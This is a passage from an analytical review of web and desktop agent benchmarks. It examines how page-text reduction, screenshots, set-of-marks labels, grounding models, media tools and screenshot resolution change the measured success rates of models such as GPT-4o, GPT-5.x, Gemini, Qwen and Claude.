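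Most gains were between 2 and 6 points. Gemini at its small budget gained the most, rising from 28.5% to 39.4% when it could see the last four pages. Models generally repeated their previous action less often when they could see earlier pages, particularly with a small thinking budget. This suggests that they had been losing track of what they had already tried.

The record of changes worked about as well as full pages for most models, at roughly a third of the length. An analysis in *Region4Web* suggests this is because full copies of earlier pages are mostly repetition. In recorded tasks on 137 real websites, 53% of the actions that stayed on the same page changed nothing in the DOM, and 74% changed less than 5% of it.

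WorkArena L1 runs end after 15 steps, and longer tasks might show a larger or smaller benefit from history. The team also didn't test history together with HTML.

### Shorter pages in single-step tests

The NEC results go against the usual practice of shortening pages, but other evidence supports that practice. Some of it comes from single-step tests, in which the model only has to pick the right element on a saved page.

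*Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) describes D2Snap, a program that shrinks a page without picking out individual elements. It leaves buttons and other interactive elements unchanged, merges nested containers, rewrites tables and other formatted content in a compact notation, and drops the least relevant sentences and attributes. Three settings control how much it merges containers, drops sentences and drops attributes.

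The test used 52 saved pages from 18 Online-Mind2Web tasks and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to name every element needed to make progress on the task and was not penalized for naming extra ones.

| Page text | Average tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, cut off after about 8,000 tokens | 8,121 | 38% |
| D2Snap, all nesting removed | 7,178 | 67% |
| D2Snap, heavy merging | 17,358 | 73% |
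| D2Snap, lightest setting | 24,352 | 73% |

The 29-point gap between the first two rows comes mostly from which parts of the page the harness removed, since the rows have about the same length. Cutting off the end of a page removes every button below the cut, whereas D2Snap keeps the buttons and removes some of the text around them.

The smaller differences are less convincing. Each page counts for about 2 points, so the 6-point gap between the second row and the last two is a difference of about three pages. Schiepanski and Piël also conclude that nesting is an especially useful feature, because their score fell to 65% in a setting that merged most of the containers but kept more of the rest. That conclusion is also based on a difference of only three or four pages. The experiment provides no evidence that GPT-4o needed a short page, because the lightest setting tied for the best result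 and they did not test the full HTML.

A forced token limit can also make a harness failure look like a model failure. When Schiepanski and Piël required D2Snap to fit each page into 4,096 tokens, it failed in 58% of cases. The model's success rate was 29%, largely because it often had no page to work from.

In *Prune4Web*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model write its own filter. A planner looks at a screenshot and writes the next sub-task, such as "find the rate button". A model then chooses keywords for that sub-task and weights each one. An ordinary program uses the weighted keywords to score every interactive element on the page, counting matches in visible text most, and keeps the 20 best. Finally, a model picks one of them.

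To test the filter by itself, the researchers supplied the correct sub-task at every step. A 3-billion-parameter model they had trained for this work picked the right element 46.8% of the time from the full HTML and 88.3% of the time from the filtered list. When the list always contained the right element, accuracy was 90.3%, so the filter's omissions lowered this model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

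GPT-4o was less good at choosing keywords. Its filter kept the right element in 85.6% of cases, and its final accuracy was 80.7%. In about three quarters of its failures, then, the right element had already gone from the list, and no choice from that list could have been correct. If an evaluator counted only the wrong clicks, they would blame the model's final choice for an error made by the filter. (GPT-4o chose the keywords too, so in this case both errors belong to the same model, but many harnesses use a filter that the tested model doesn't control.)

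With 88.3% accuracy at each step, an agent would finish only 29% of ten-step tasks, even with a perfect planner, if the steps were independent. In a small test on live websites, the 3-billion-parameter model with the filter completed 5.2% of tasks. GPT-4o completed 42.1% whether it used the program or picked the shortlist itself, while GPT-4o-mini improved from 26.3% to 31.6% with the program. Zhang and colleagues report 30 tasks, but the percentages fit 19, in which case GPT-4o-mini completed just one more task with the program.

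### Shorter pages in full tasks

Better evidence for reduction comes from WebArena, where the agent has to finish the whole task. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, raised the success rate of GPT-4-Turbo on its 812 tasks from 16.5% to 43.1% without any extra training. Enomoto and colleagues cite this work as evidence that removing irrelevant elements helps, but the agent differed from its baseline in many ways:

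- Yang and colleagues removed commands that the model used badly, such as hovering and switching tabs, and added one for taking notes.
- They removed scrolling and gave the model the whole page at once, because the agent tended to scroll up and down when it didn't know what to do.
- They merged elements that repeated the same label, and rewrote tables and lists more compactly.
- They kept selected parts of earlier pages, and let the model write and revise a plan.

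The page text grew from an average of 2,210 tokens per step for the original agent to 2,931 for the final one. Showing whole pages roughly doubled the length, from 1,652 to 3,376 tokens, and removing repetition reduced it only to 2,891. So the 26.6-point gain supports changing the interface, but it doesn't measure the effect of shortening the text.

The changes to the commands also affected how long the agent ran. After the first change, the average run went from 6.2 steps to 13.3, which suggests that the original agent had often stopped too early. A reader could easily have taken the original 16.5% as a limit of GPT-4-Turbo, when it was less than half of what the model could do on this benchmark.

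By 2026, a newer model could match this score without the redesign. In *Region4Web*, GPT-5.1 completes 45.2% of the WebArena tasks with an ordinary accessibility tree, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders. *Region4Web* then tests whether a shorter tree improves the score.

Its method starts with a small trained model that divides the tree into regions, such as a menu or a set of search filters. Another small model writes a line about the purpose of each region and a summary of its current state. When the agent arrives on a new page, the main model reads these descriptions and picks the regions that matter for its task. It then sees those regions in full and only the stated purpose of the others. If it has picked badly, it can use a command called `view_all` to bring back the whole page.

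| Model | Ordinary tree | With selected regions | Change in tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% | 47.5% | −30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.4% | 41.6% | −52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.4% | 43.4% | −37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.2% | 39.9% | −54% |

Each gain is small enough to be chance, but all four models improved while reading much less. GPT-5.1 did better on the shopping, code-hosting and map sites but worse on the forum and the content management system.

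A further test used GPT-5.1 on 165 of the tasks. The agent completed 48.5% of them with the ordinary tree, 50.3% with region descriptions added and nothing removed, and 53.9% with the complete method, which used 3,814 tokens per step. A filter that picked single elements instead of regions used 4,013 tokens per step, and with it the agent completed 46.1%, less than with the ordinary tree. The two shortened versions were nearly the same length but differed by 13 tasks, so, as with D2Snap, what the harness keeps affects the result.

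The `view_all` command, which agents used in 38% of tasks, may be part of the reason. It takes an extra command, but it lets the model recover a button that the filter dropped, which is impossible with an ordinary filter.

### Removing pieces until a run fails

All of these designs start with a guess about which parts of a page matter. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by deleting parts of the HTML from successful runs and checking whether the agent then failed. The same NEC team ran the first study, so this isn't an independent check of those results.

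They treat each tag, each attribute and each stretch of text as a separate piece. Let H be the HTML at one step of a successful run. For any set X of pieces from H, let f(X) = 1 if deleting X makes the run fail, and f(X) = 0 otherwise. The minimal failure set is the smallest set whose deletion causes failure:

X* = argmin |X| over all X ⊆ H with f(X) = 1.

Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the team used a shortcut:

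1. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 attempted the tasks and listed, at each step, the pieces of HTML that they had relied on.
2. The researchers deleted everything on the list for one step and let the agent continue from there, twice.
3. If it failed both times, they looked for a smaller set by restoring pieces in groups, until restoring any one of the remaining pieces would have prevented the failure.

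The WorkArena experiment removed everything the agent had called relevant at each of 321 steps. At 240 of them, the agent still did not fail twice. Real pages often repeat information, and the agent may also have found another route or been wrong about what it relied on. The remaining 81 steps led to 59 usable failure sets. About 80% of these sets contained a single piece, so at some steps losing one attribute or label turned a success into a failure.

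On WorkArena, about 31% of these sets contain ordinary text, 22% contain the `value` attribute, 17% contain `id` and 10% contain `class`. Accessibility trees omit `class`, so this is some direct evidence that a successful run can need a detail found only in HTML. The evidence is limited because 10% is only six cases and the models had been reading HTML. With a tree, they might have relied on something else.

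On WebLinx, a benchmark of single steps on many real sites, text appears in 60% of the failure sets, and no attribute except link addresses appears in more than 7%. A filter that keeps text and removes attributes would therefore look much safer on WebLinx than on WorkArena.

Enomoto and colleagues use the failure sets to grade filters. A filter's coverage is the share of cases in which it keeps every piece of the failure set. This is stricter than necessary for sets with more than one piece, because restoring any one piece is enough to prevent the failure. Across 32 filter settings on WorkArena, the rank correlation between coverage and the success rate on full tasks was 0.89. The full runs used different models from the ones that had produced the failure sets, so the sets seem to reflect what the tasks require and not just one model's behavior.

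Coverage is also quick to calculate. It took 48 minutes, while running all 32 settings on just 33 WorkArena tasks with one model took 232 hours of computing time. The length of such runs may help to explain why evaluators so often test a model with a single interface.

Finally, the team used the failure sets to develop a filter for each benchmark. On WorkArena, the filter kept about a fifth of the HTML and cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, kept 84% of its original success rate on full tasks. On WebLinx, a similar filter made the agent 3.1 times as fast and kept 89% of the original success rate, but only for single steps. These are good results for making an agent faster, but testing the model with the WorkArena filter would understate its success rate by about a sixth.

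### Why reduction and full HTML can both win

AgentOccam and Region4Web show that a well-made accessibility tree can beat a standard one, but they don't test either tree against full HTML. GPT-5.1 could therefore gain from a better tree on WebArena and gain more from HTML on WorkArena without the results contradicting each other.

The effect of the text format also depends on the model. The largest benefit from a filter, in Prune4Web, went to a model with 3 billion parameters, and the first NEC study also found that many weaker models do better with less text. This may be changing with newer models. Most open models in the first study did worse with HTML than with an accessibility tree, but in the second study, the newer Qwen3.5-122B did better with full HTML than with a fifth of it. The comparisons differ, since a filtered page of HTML is not an accessibility tree, but the second result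 is a reason not to assume that an open model needs a short page.

Filter quality also matters. A filter that sometimes removes the button the agent needs can still help a model that struggles with long inputs. A stronger model has little to gain from the shorter text and is still hurt by the missing buttons.

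## Experiments that add or substitute pictures

Rewriting a page's text can change a success rate by nearly twenty points, even though the model still reads text and identifies elements by number. Switching to plain screenshots changes both what the model sees and how it has to click. Experiments with pictures therefore mix two questions: whether the model needed to see the page, and whether it could click accurately on what it saw.

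Models were already known to have trouble pointing to places in an image in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was new. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) describes the model as relatively weak at picking out exact places, but leaves open whether it lacked the ability or nobody had yet elicited it. The paper proposes drawing marks on regions of the image so that the model can answer with a label that is easy to write. It concludes that GPT-4V had the ability all along and that the marks let it use that ability. That conclusion is a little generous, since a model that answers with a label no longer has to produce a position.

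### Captions, screenshots and marks on VisualWebArena

As far as Koh and colleagues knew, they were the first to test marks systematically on working websites. They ran their agents on the 910 VisualWebArena tasks with the accessibility tree alone, then with a caption added for every image, then with a screenshot as well. In the last condition, numbered boxes marked elements on the screenshot, and a text list of those elements replaced the accessibility tree.

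| What the model receives | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 7.25% | 2.20% |
| Tree and captions | 12.75% | 3.85% |
| Tree, captions and screenshot | 15.05% | 6.04% |
| Marked screenshot, captions and list of marks | 16.37% | 5.71% |

The GPT-4 column uses GPT-4 Turbo for the two text conditions and GPT-4V for the two with screenshots, so the model changes slightly halfway down the column. From top to bottom, the numbers of tasks completed are 66, 116, 137 and 149.

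Captions, which are text, produced the largest gain, accounting for 50 of the 83 extra tasks. A separate model, BLIP-2, wrote a description of each image, and the harness inserted it into the tree. With the bare tree, an agent looking for a green polo shirt can't tell it from a blue one unless the seller wrote down the colour. A text-only model also can't see the images that are part of the instructions in a quarter of the tasks. Captions supplied some of this missing information.

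Koh and colleagues concluded that strong vision models outperform text-based ones, and the scores follow that order. But GPT-4 got most of the benefit of pictures without seeing any, because BLIP-2 captioned the images for it. The 12.75% score is therefore the combined result of both models.

The captions may also have had a small unfair advantage. For some tasks, the grader uses BLIP-2 to check the final image, for example whether a shirt in the wish list is green. If BLIP-2 mislabels teal as green, the same error may appear in both the caption and the grade.

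Captions did not help the weaker text models much. Llama 2 70B went from 10 completed tasks to 6, and Mixtral from 16 to 17. With so few successes, it's hard to say whether captions hurt their performance or made no difference.

With marks, GPT-4V completed 12 more tasks, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. The gain was larger on the forum site, where the score rose from 12.4% to 17.1%, but that is about ten tasks. On the shopping site, the agent did slightly worse with marks.

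Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to pages with many small, closely packed images, where the tree doesn't help the model tell neighbouring elements apart. This is plausible, though a ten-task difference can't establish it. Gemini-Pro completed three fewer tasks with marks. Two open vision models' results barely changed, but they completed fewer than ten tasks in either condition, which left little for marks to improve.

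Every VisualWebArena task requires some visual understanding, so a text-only agent is at a disadvantage. *WebVoyager* (2024) tested an agent on tasks from 15 popular live websites, where pictures also helped. The agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, well above the rate for its text-only version. An automatic grader based on GPT-4V agreed with human judgment 85.3% of the time. The text version of a live site can be poor for reasons unrelated to images, such as buttons without names, so the gap in completion rates doesn't show how many tasks needed vision.

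### Naming an element and pointing at it

The VisualWebArena agents clicked by giving an element's number, which came from the tree in one condition and from the marks in another, so none of them had to point to a location on the screen. The 12 extra tasks are therefore an estimate of only one benefit of marks, connecting the picture to the list. Without marks, a model might see a grid of thumbnails, read a separate list of links, and have to work out that the third thumbnail in the second row is link 48.

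Marks can also save the model from having to estimate coordinates. This benefit shows up in an experiment by Cao, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Spider2-V*, a benchmark of 494 data-engineering and analysis tasks in 20 professional programs. They built it on the virtual desktop of *OSWorld* and followed the same approach to marks, drawing boxes around visible elements that the accessibility tree lists. The model acts by writing short Python programs that move the mouse and press keys. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-4o scored as follows:

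| What GPT-4o receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | 4.2% |
| Accessibility tree | 12.6% |
| Tree and screenshot | 11.4% |
| Tree and screenshot with marks | 15.6% |

Unlike the browser tree shown earlier, this desktop tree gives each element's position and size, so a text agent can copy the coordinates it needs. With marks, the model can write a name such as `index_34`, which stands for coordinates taken from the tree. Only the agent with a plain screenshot has to judge the position by eye, and it scored a third as high as the text agent. Cao and colleagues concluded that it failed because it couldn't pinpoint elements.

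The smaller differences are less certain. Even if the subset had included all 494 tasks, the standard error of a difference between two scores near 12% would be about 2 points. Adding a screenshot lowered the tree agent's score by only 1.2 points, which is weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' view that text and picture need marks to connect them. The 4.2-point gain from marks is better evidence, though still not conclusive.

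An interface that is only a little worse at each step can produce the fourfold gap between the first and last rows. Spider2-V tasks take roughly ten actions on average. By the earlier formula for independent steps, a 4.2% success rate over ten steps corresponds to 73% reliability per step and 15.6% corresponds to 83%, a difference of one extra mistake in every ten actions.

Half of the benchmark's instructions include a step-by-step plan. With all the aids in place, including marks, GPT-4o completed 16.2% of the tasks with a plan and 11.3% of those without one. Cao and colleagues took the low score with a plan as a sign that models are poor at turning intended actions into clicks. But software supplied the coordinates of every marked element in this test, so pointing can't explain all of the remaining failures. Cao and colleagues also mention slow cloud services, unexpected pop-up windows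 and spreadsheets with too many cells to locate reliably.

When the harness also gave GPT-4o error messages identifying failed commands, the score for tree plus screenshot rose from 11.4% to 13.6%, about half the gain from marks. If only the text agent got these messages, a comparison would make text observations look better than they are.

In the main Spider2-V results, the interface also varies with the model. GPT-4V scored 14.0% with marked screenshots, while Llama 3 70B, which couldn't accept images, scored 2.0% with the accessibility tree. Since GPT-4o lost only 3 points when it had the tree alone, the interface probably explains a small part of that 12-point gap. Still, the 2.0% is Llama's score with one text format, which Cao and colleagues cut off at 5,000 tokens.

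### How marks can fail

Average scores can hide steps where the marks hindered the agent. Some of these problems come directly from how the harness makes the marks.

A control that the software misses gets no number. How much this matters depends on the action interface. A Spider2-V agent writes its own mouse commands, so it can still estimate the control's position and try to click there. The VisualWebArena agents could not do this.

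The marks also cover part of the page. A label measuring 20 by 14 pixels would hide nearly half of a 24-by-24-pixel toolbar icon if placed on top of it. The model could still click the icon but might not be able to identify it. Labels can also hide small text. With marks, GPT-4V completed 13.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks that required reading text in images and 16.9% of the others. Koh and colleagues suggest that reading such text may be a bottleneck. Covered text might contribute, but there is no matching figure for unmarked screenshots, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

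Crowded pages make both problems worse, although Koh and colleagues think marks help most there because the model can name one of many similar objects. The labels may overlap neighbouring elements, and a number placed between two thumbnails could belong to either. A model that has identified the right photo may then choose the number of the one beside it, which looks the same in the run's log as failing to recognise the photo.

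Selecting elements by number also removes the margin for error that clicking by coordinates allows. If a button is 100 pixels wide and the model aims at its centre, it can be off by 40 pixels horizontally and still press the button. A model that writes 12 instead of 21 presses something unrelated. In a sample error message from Spider2-V, a program defined `index_34` and then tried to click on `index_343`. Nothing had that name, so the command failed and the harness could report it. If another element had been called `index_343`, the program would have clicked on it without any error.

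The numbers may also change from page to page. VisualWebArena uses the numbers assigned on the current page, so an agent that remembers from an earlier step that Save was 12 may press the wrong button.

A model tested with marks doesn't have to point, but it has to read small labels, match them to objects and copy numbers correctly. Marks helped a model that pointed as badly as GPT-4o did in 2024, but they could hurt one that points well.

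### Newer models

The 2024 results don't show what current models can do. Two experiments from 2026 repeat parts of the comparison, and they support different conclusions.

*A11y-Compressor* reports a test of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model small enough to run locally, on 358 OSWorld tasks. The model had 15 steps per task and received a screenshot, an ordinary accessibility tree, or a shortened tree that separates dialogs from the elements behind them and groups the rest by region. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

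| Tasks | Screenshot | Ordinary tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 358 | 25 (7.0%) | 56 (15.6%) | 74 (20.7%) |
| Chrome browser (44) | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Thunderbird email (15) | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Spreadsheet (46) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Several programs at once (93) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers ran every task twice and counted it as completed if either attempt succeeded. This inflates the scores, but it can't be why the ordinary tree scored higher than the screenshot. The average score for a single attempt must be between half the reported score and the full score, so it is at least 7.8% for the tree and at most 7.0% for the screenshot. The gap for a single attempt could still be much smaller than the reported 8.6 points.

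The interface made no visible difference to tasks that involve several programs. The model completed ten of these tasks with each of the three interfaces. Perhaps the tasks were too long for a 15-step limit, or the model had trouble planning them. An evaluator who tested only on these tasks would conclude that screenshots were as good as text.

The gain from the shortened tree is less certain than the gap between text and screenshots. The shortened tree used 22% as many tokens as the ordinary one, and the agent completed 18 more tasks with it. But none of its three parts improved the total when used alone. Detecting dialogs and grouping by region each gave 48 successes, and removing redundant material gave 56, the same as the ordinary tree. The parts may work only in combination, or chance may account for some of the 18 additional tasks.

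Two interfaces can lead to the same failure for different reasons, as happened when an agent met a privacy dialog on a flight-booking site. With a screenshot, it recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. With the ordinary tree, it could name the elements but did not realise that the dialog blocked the ones behind it. With the shortened tree, it changed the settings in the dialog, confirmed them and went on with the task. The screenshot agent understood the situation but couldn't hit the button, so we can infer little from its failure about whether the model understands dialogs.

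The paper concludes that screenshots alone are insufficient for general computer tasks, even with a strong local model. The experiment supports this only for Qwen3-VL-32B in this harness. It didn't include marks, so it can't show whether they would have helped the screenshot agent succeed.

The pattern is different for two proprietary models. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of a set of desktop tasks with screenshots, 59.0% with a tree and screenshot, and 56.4% with marks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 61.5%, 68.0% and 56.4%, respectively. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks for this comparison, but five of the six percentages match whole numbers out of 39. If there were 39 tasks, GPT-5.2 completed one fewer with marks than with the other two interfaces, and Claude completed two fewer with marks than with screenshots alone. The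 68.0% doesn't match any whole number out of 39 and may come from a different run.

A test of this size can't establish that marks harm these models. The tasks also contain planted instructions meant to mislead the agent, so the score depends partly on how the agent responds to them. But both models completed more than half of the tasks from plain screenshots, and neither showed the large drop in performance that GPT-4o had shown without marks in 2024. The 2024 ranking, with marks at the top and plain screenshots far below, should therefore not be the default assumption for newer proprietary models. Training models to click on coordinates may be one reason for the change.

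Some harness designers still use marks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted web applications, gives its standard agent an accessibility tree and a marked screenshot. The paper doesn't compare this combination with text alone or a plain screenshot, so it can't show whether the marks help the newer models it tests.

### When the information is in a video

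Even perfect pointing doesn't help a model that never receives the relevant picture. WebArena-Pro tests this with questions about videos, such as whether a clip about electronics shows anyone soldering. An ordinary screenshot shows at most one frame, so Kerboua and colleagues added a tool that transcribes the sound and another that extracts evenly spaced frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro could instead receive the video directly.

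They then looked for tasks that a model shouldn't be able to solve from titles, thumbnails or other page information. On the 23 video tasks of this kind, the models completed:

| Model | No media tools | Transcripts and frames | Video sent directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0 | 7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 18 | not tested |

Without the tools, Gemini would have looked almost incapable of answering questions about videos. Kerboua and colleagues attribute its one success to a correct guess, which is plausible because some questions have yes-or-no answers. Claude's five successes may also include guesses, or Claude may have reached the content another way, since it ran in Claude Code, a programming agent with its own tools.

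As with the captions on VisualWebArena, converting the material into a simpler form gave most of the benefit. Gemini completed only one more task when it received the video itself. But the conversion can also remove information needed for the answer. In the soldering example, the transcript that Qwen received never mentioned soldering. Qwen also received ten frames, taken about 16 seconds apart, and two of them happened to show a soldering iron. At that spacing, the frames would capture an eight-second shot only about half the time, and nothing in the model's input would indicate that a shot was missing.

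The results were much worse for 20 tasks that depended on audio. With the tools, Claude went from one success to three, and Gemini from none to one. A transcript leaves out most of what matters in music, but Gemini completed only two of the tasks even when it received the audio directly, so the missing sound explains few of its failures.

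## Experiments on pixel control and image resolution

An agent that clicks by coordinates can fail by choosing the wrong button or by choosing the right one and missing it, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Several studies have tried to separate these failures by having a person or another system do the pointing.

### A person carries out the plan

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, built an agent called SeeAct around GPT-4V. At each step, the model looked at a screenshot and described its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. A second stage then had to match that description to an element on the page. The team compared three automatic ways of doing this:

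- Attributes: GPT-4V writes down the element's text and type, and a program searches the DOM for a match.
- Choices: a small trained model shortlists 50 elements, and GPT-4V picks one from their HTML, reading them in groups of 17.
- Marks: GPT-4V sees the shortlisted elements on a set-of-marks screenshot and names a label.

In a fourth condition, a person read the description and picked the element that the model seemed to mean. The table shows the share of correct steps on saved pages for 30 tasks from each of the Mind2Web benchmark's three test sets.

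| How SeeAct finds the element | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Marks | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Choices | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

GPT-4V described the right action on more than 60% of steps, but an evaluator who tested it only with marks would have measured a success rate of around 20%. Bad grounding may lower the score a little less than the table indicates, because a person can make sense of a vague description that no program could match. Zheng and colleagues call the condition in which a person interprets the descriptions an approximation.

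They also examined 100 steps on which the model's description was right but its label was wrong. In 54 of them, the target had no labelled box in the picture, and the model made up a label when it should have answered "NA". In the other 46, the model found the right box but gave a different box's label.

Another problem with saved pages is that only the recorded route counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran 90 tasks on live websites and had a person judge the outcome. SeeAct completed 34 of them (38%) with the choices method and 46 (51%) when a person carried out its descriptions. On saved pages, where every step had to match the record, the same two versions completed only 3.3% and 13.3%.

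GPT-4V failed about 12 live tasks because of grounding errors, and another 44, nearly half of the total, even when a person did the clicking. The first number is uncertain because the 13-point difference between the two sets of runs has a standard error of about 7 points if we treat them as independent.

### Training a model to point

None of SeeAct's automatic methods used coordinates. Members of the same group at Ohio State University then replaced the shortlist with UGround, a separate model trained only to turn a description into a point on the screen. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent should see only what a person sees, because HTML is long and full of irrelevant material and accessibility trees depend on website owners to label things properly. It cites a 2024 survey of a million home pages in which 95.9% had accessibility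 errors, such as images without descriptions. It also argues that a rendered page contains all the information users need.

That last claim is too strong for a single screenshot, which leaves out everything below the edge of the window. The argument about labels is good, though, because a button without a name is useless in a tree but often obvious in a picture.

Web pages make it easy to train a model to point, because the browser records both what each element is and where it appears. A program can produce examples in bulk, each with a screenshot, a description ("the heart button under the Pokémon shirt") and the coordinates of the element's centre. Gou and colleagues collected 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, mostly in this way, and trained their model, UGround, to output the coordinates as ordinary text.

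The ScreenSpot benchmark has 1,272 short instructions, each with a screenshot and a box around the correct target. A click counts if it lands inside the box. GPT-4o hit the target 18.3% of the time on its own. When GPT-4o only described the target and UGround chose where to click, the pair hit it 81.4% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from UGround, which scored 73.3% using the original instructions alone. But GPT-4o's descriptions made UGround more accurate, which suggests that GPT-4o interpreted more than 18% of the instructions correctly.

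The effect on whole tasks was smaller. On live websites, switching from HTML to screenshots with UGround raised GPT-4's success rate from 21.1% to 23.1% and lowered GPT-4o's from 22.1% to 19.2%. By this point, screenshots worked about as well as text on these tasks, although the paper's abstract claims that its agents outperform the text-based ones.

In a test of 116 Android phone tasks, GPT-4o completed 38 with the original UGround and 51 with a version trained on the same data but built on a newer base model. The planner was the same in both cases, so the 13 extra tasks probably come from better pointing.

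Gou and colleagues also read samples of failed cases from three of their benchmarks. Wrong plans were now the most common cause of failure in all three, usually because GPT-4o had accurately described the wrong element. Many of the remaining pointing errors involved unfamiliar icons, such as a stylised dollar sign for the payment app Zelle. Gou and colleagues count these as grounding errors, but a model that fails because it doesn't know Zelle's logo lacks knowledge as much as pointing skill.

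Later research scaled up this kind of training. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes OS-Atlas, a collection of 13 million examples, and the Phi-Ground project's finding that plain-text coordinates work better than more elaborate encodings. From late 2024, companies released models that plan and point without a separate grounding model, including Anthropic's computer-use tool and OpenAI's Operator.

These models have made older statements about pixel control obsolete. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The score came from a single run in a category that excludes accessibility trees and actions written as code. However, a model that both plans and points is harder to diagnose, because researchers can't replace only the part that points to see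 what changes.

### How shrinking a screenshot causes misses

Even a model that can click accurately depends on the screenshot it receives. Harnesses and model providers often shrink large screenshots to save computation. The model then gives a position on the smaller screenshot, and the harness has to convert it to a position on the real screen.

Suppose a screen is 2,560 pixels wide and the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,280. An icon that runs from x = 1800 to x = 1812 now runs from 900 to 906, with its centre at 903. If the model outputs 907, an error of 4 pixels, the harness doubles this to 1814 and the click lands 2 pixels outside the icon. In the full-size screenshot, the centre is at 1806, so the same 4-pixel error would put the click at 1810, inside the icon.

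In general, let s be the screen's width divided by the picture's width. An error of e pixels in the picture becomes an error of s·e on the screen. A model that aims at the centre of a target w pixels wide therefore hits it, horizontally, only if

s·|e| < w/2.

The effect can be large for small targets. If the model's errors in each direction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 picture pixels, it hits a 12-by-12-pixel icon 91% of the time when the picture is full size and 47% of the time when it is half size. It hits a 100-by-30-pixel button about 99% of the time or more at both sizes. An agent might therefore do well on ordinary web forms and badly in a spreadsheet's toolbar, even if it understands both equally well.

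This calculation assumes the model is off by the same number of pixels whatever the size of the picture. If its errors shrink along with the picture, converting the coordinates does no harm. But shrinking still removes detail, since the icon goes from 144 pixels to 36, and at that size a model may be unable to tell a printer from a floppy disk.

The harness can also convert the coordinates incorrectly. If it doesn't double them, a correct answer of 903 produces a click at 903 on the real screen, halfway to the icon. Nearly every click will then miss, and in a log that shows only failed clicks, the model will appear to aim badly. In its developer guide, OpenAI tells developers to convert coordinates whenever they shrink a screenshot, and to check the screenshot and coordinates if clicks miss.

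### What happens when the model can zoom in

Benchmarks with small targets show how much this matters. In *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), which covers professional software, the average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel image, those areas equal squares 25 and 136 pixels wide, respectively. *GUI-Libra* (2026) notes that the original screens go up to 5,120 by 2,880 pixels.

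*DiMo-GUI* (2025) reports that accuracy drops significantly as resolution rises. This doesn't prove resolution is the cause, because high-resolution screenshots often come from professional programs with crowded layouts and obscure icons. A more informative experiment would keep the screens and the model the same and change only how the screens are shown to the model.

*MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter MAI-UI model scored 67.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with one look at the screen and 73.5% when it could zoom in. On UI-Vision, another pointing benchmark, zooming raised its score less, from 47.1% to 49.2%.

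*MEGA-GUI* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to crop the screen to the relevant region, then gave the crop to UI-TARS-72B, which did the pointing. Enlarging the crop to three times its size raised accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 38 of 1,581 tasks, even though enlargement only interpolates between existing pixels and adds no information. The extra hits must come from how the pointing model handles objects of different sizes. Three was the best of the enlargement factors tested, so luck may account for part of the gain, but the gain was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test with reworded instructions.

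Other systems differ mainly in when they zoom. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) describes a model that roughly estimates the target's location on the whole screen and then works on the area around it. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) makes a second pass only when the target seems small. In *RankGround* (2026), a separate small model chooses the crop, so the main model needs only one pass. As with set-of-marks, other software then does part of the search, so a success is weaker evidence that the main model can find targets on its own.

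### One model with two scores

These experiments score single clicks. For the effect of image resolution on whole tasks, the most striking evidence is a footnote from OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) reported a score of 64.7% for that model on OSWorld-Verified. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 a month later, its comparison table listed GPT-5.3-Codex at 74.0%. According to a footnote, the model reaches the higher score with a new API parameter "that preserves the original image resolution".

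| Model | Score in February | Score in March | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | not yet released | 75.0% | |

The benchmark has roughly 360 tasks, so the 9.3-point gain is about 33 tasks, or a quarter of those that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI cites a human score of 72.4%, so the same model appeared worse than people at operating a computer in February and slightly better in March.

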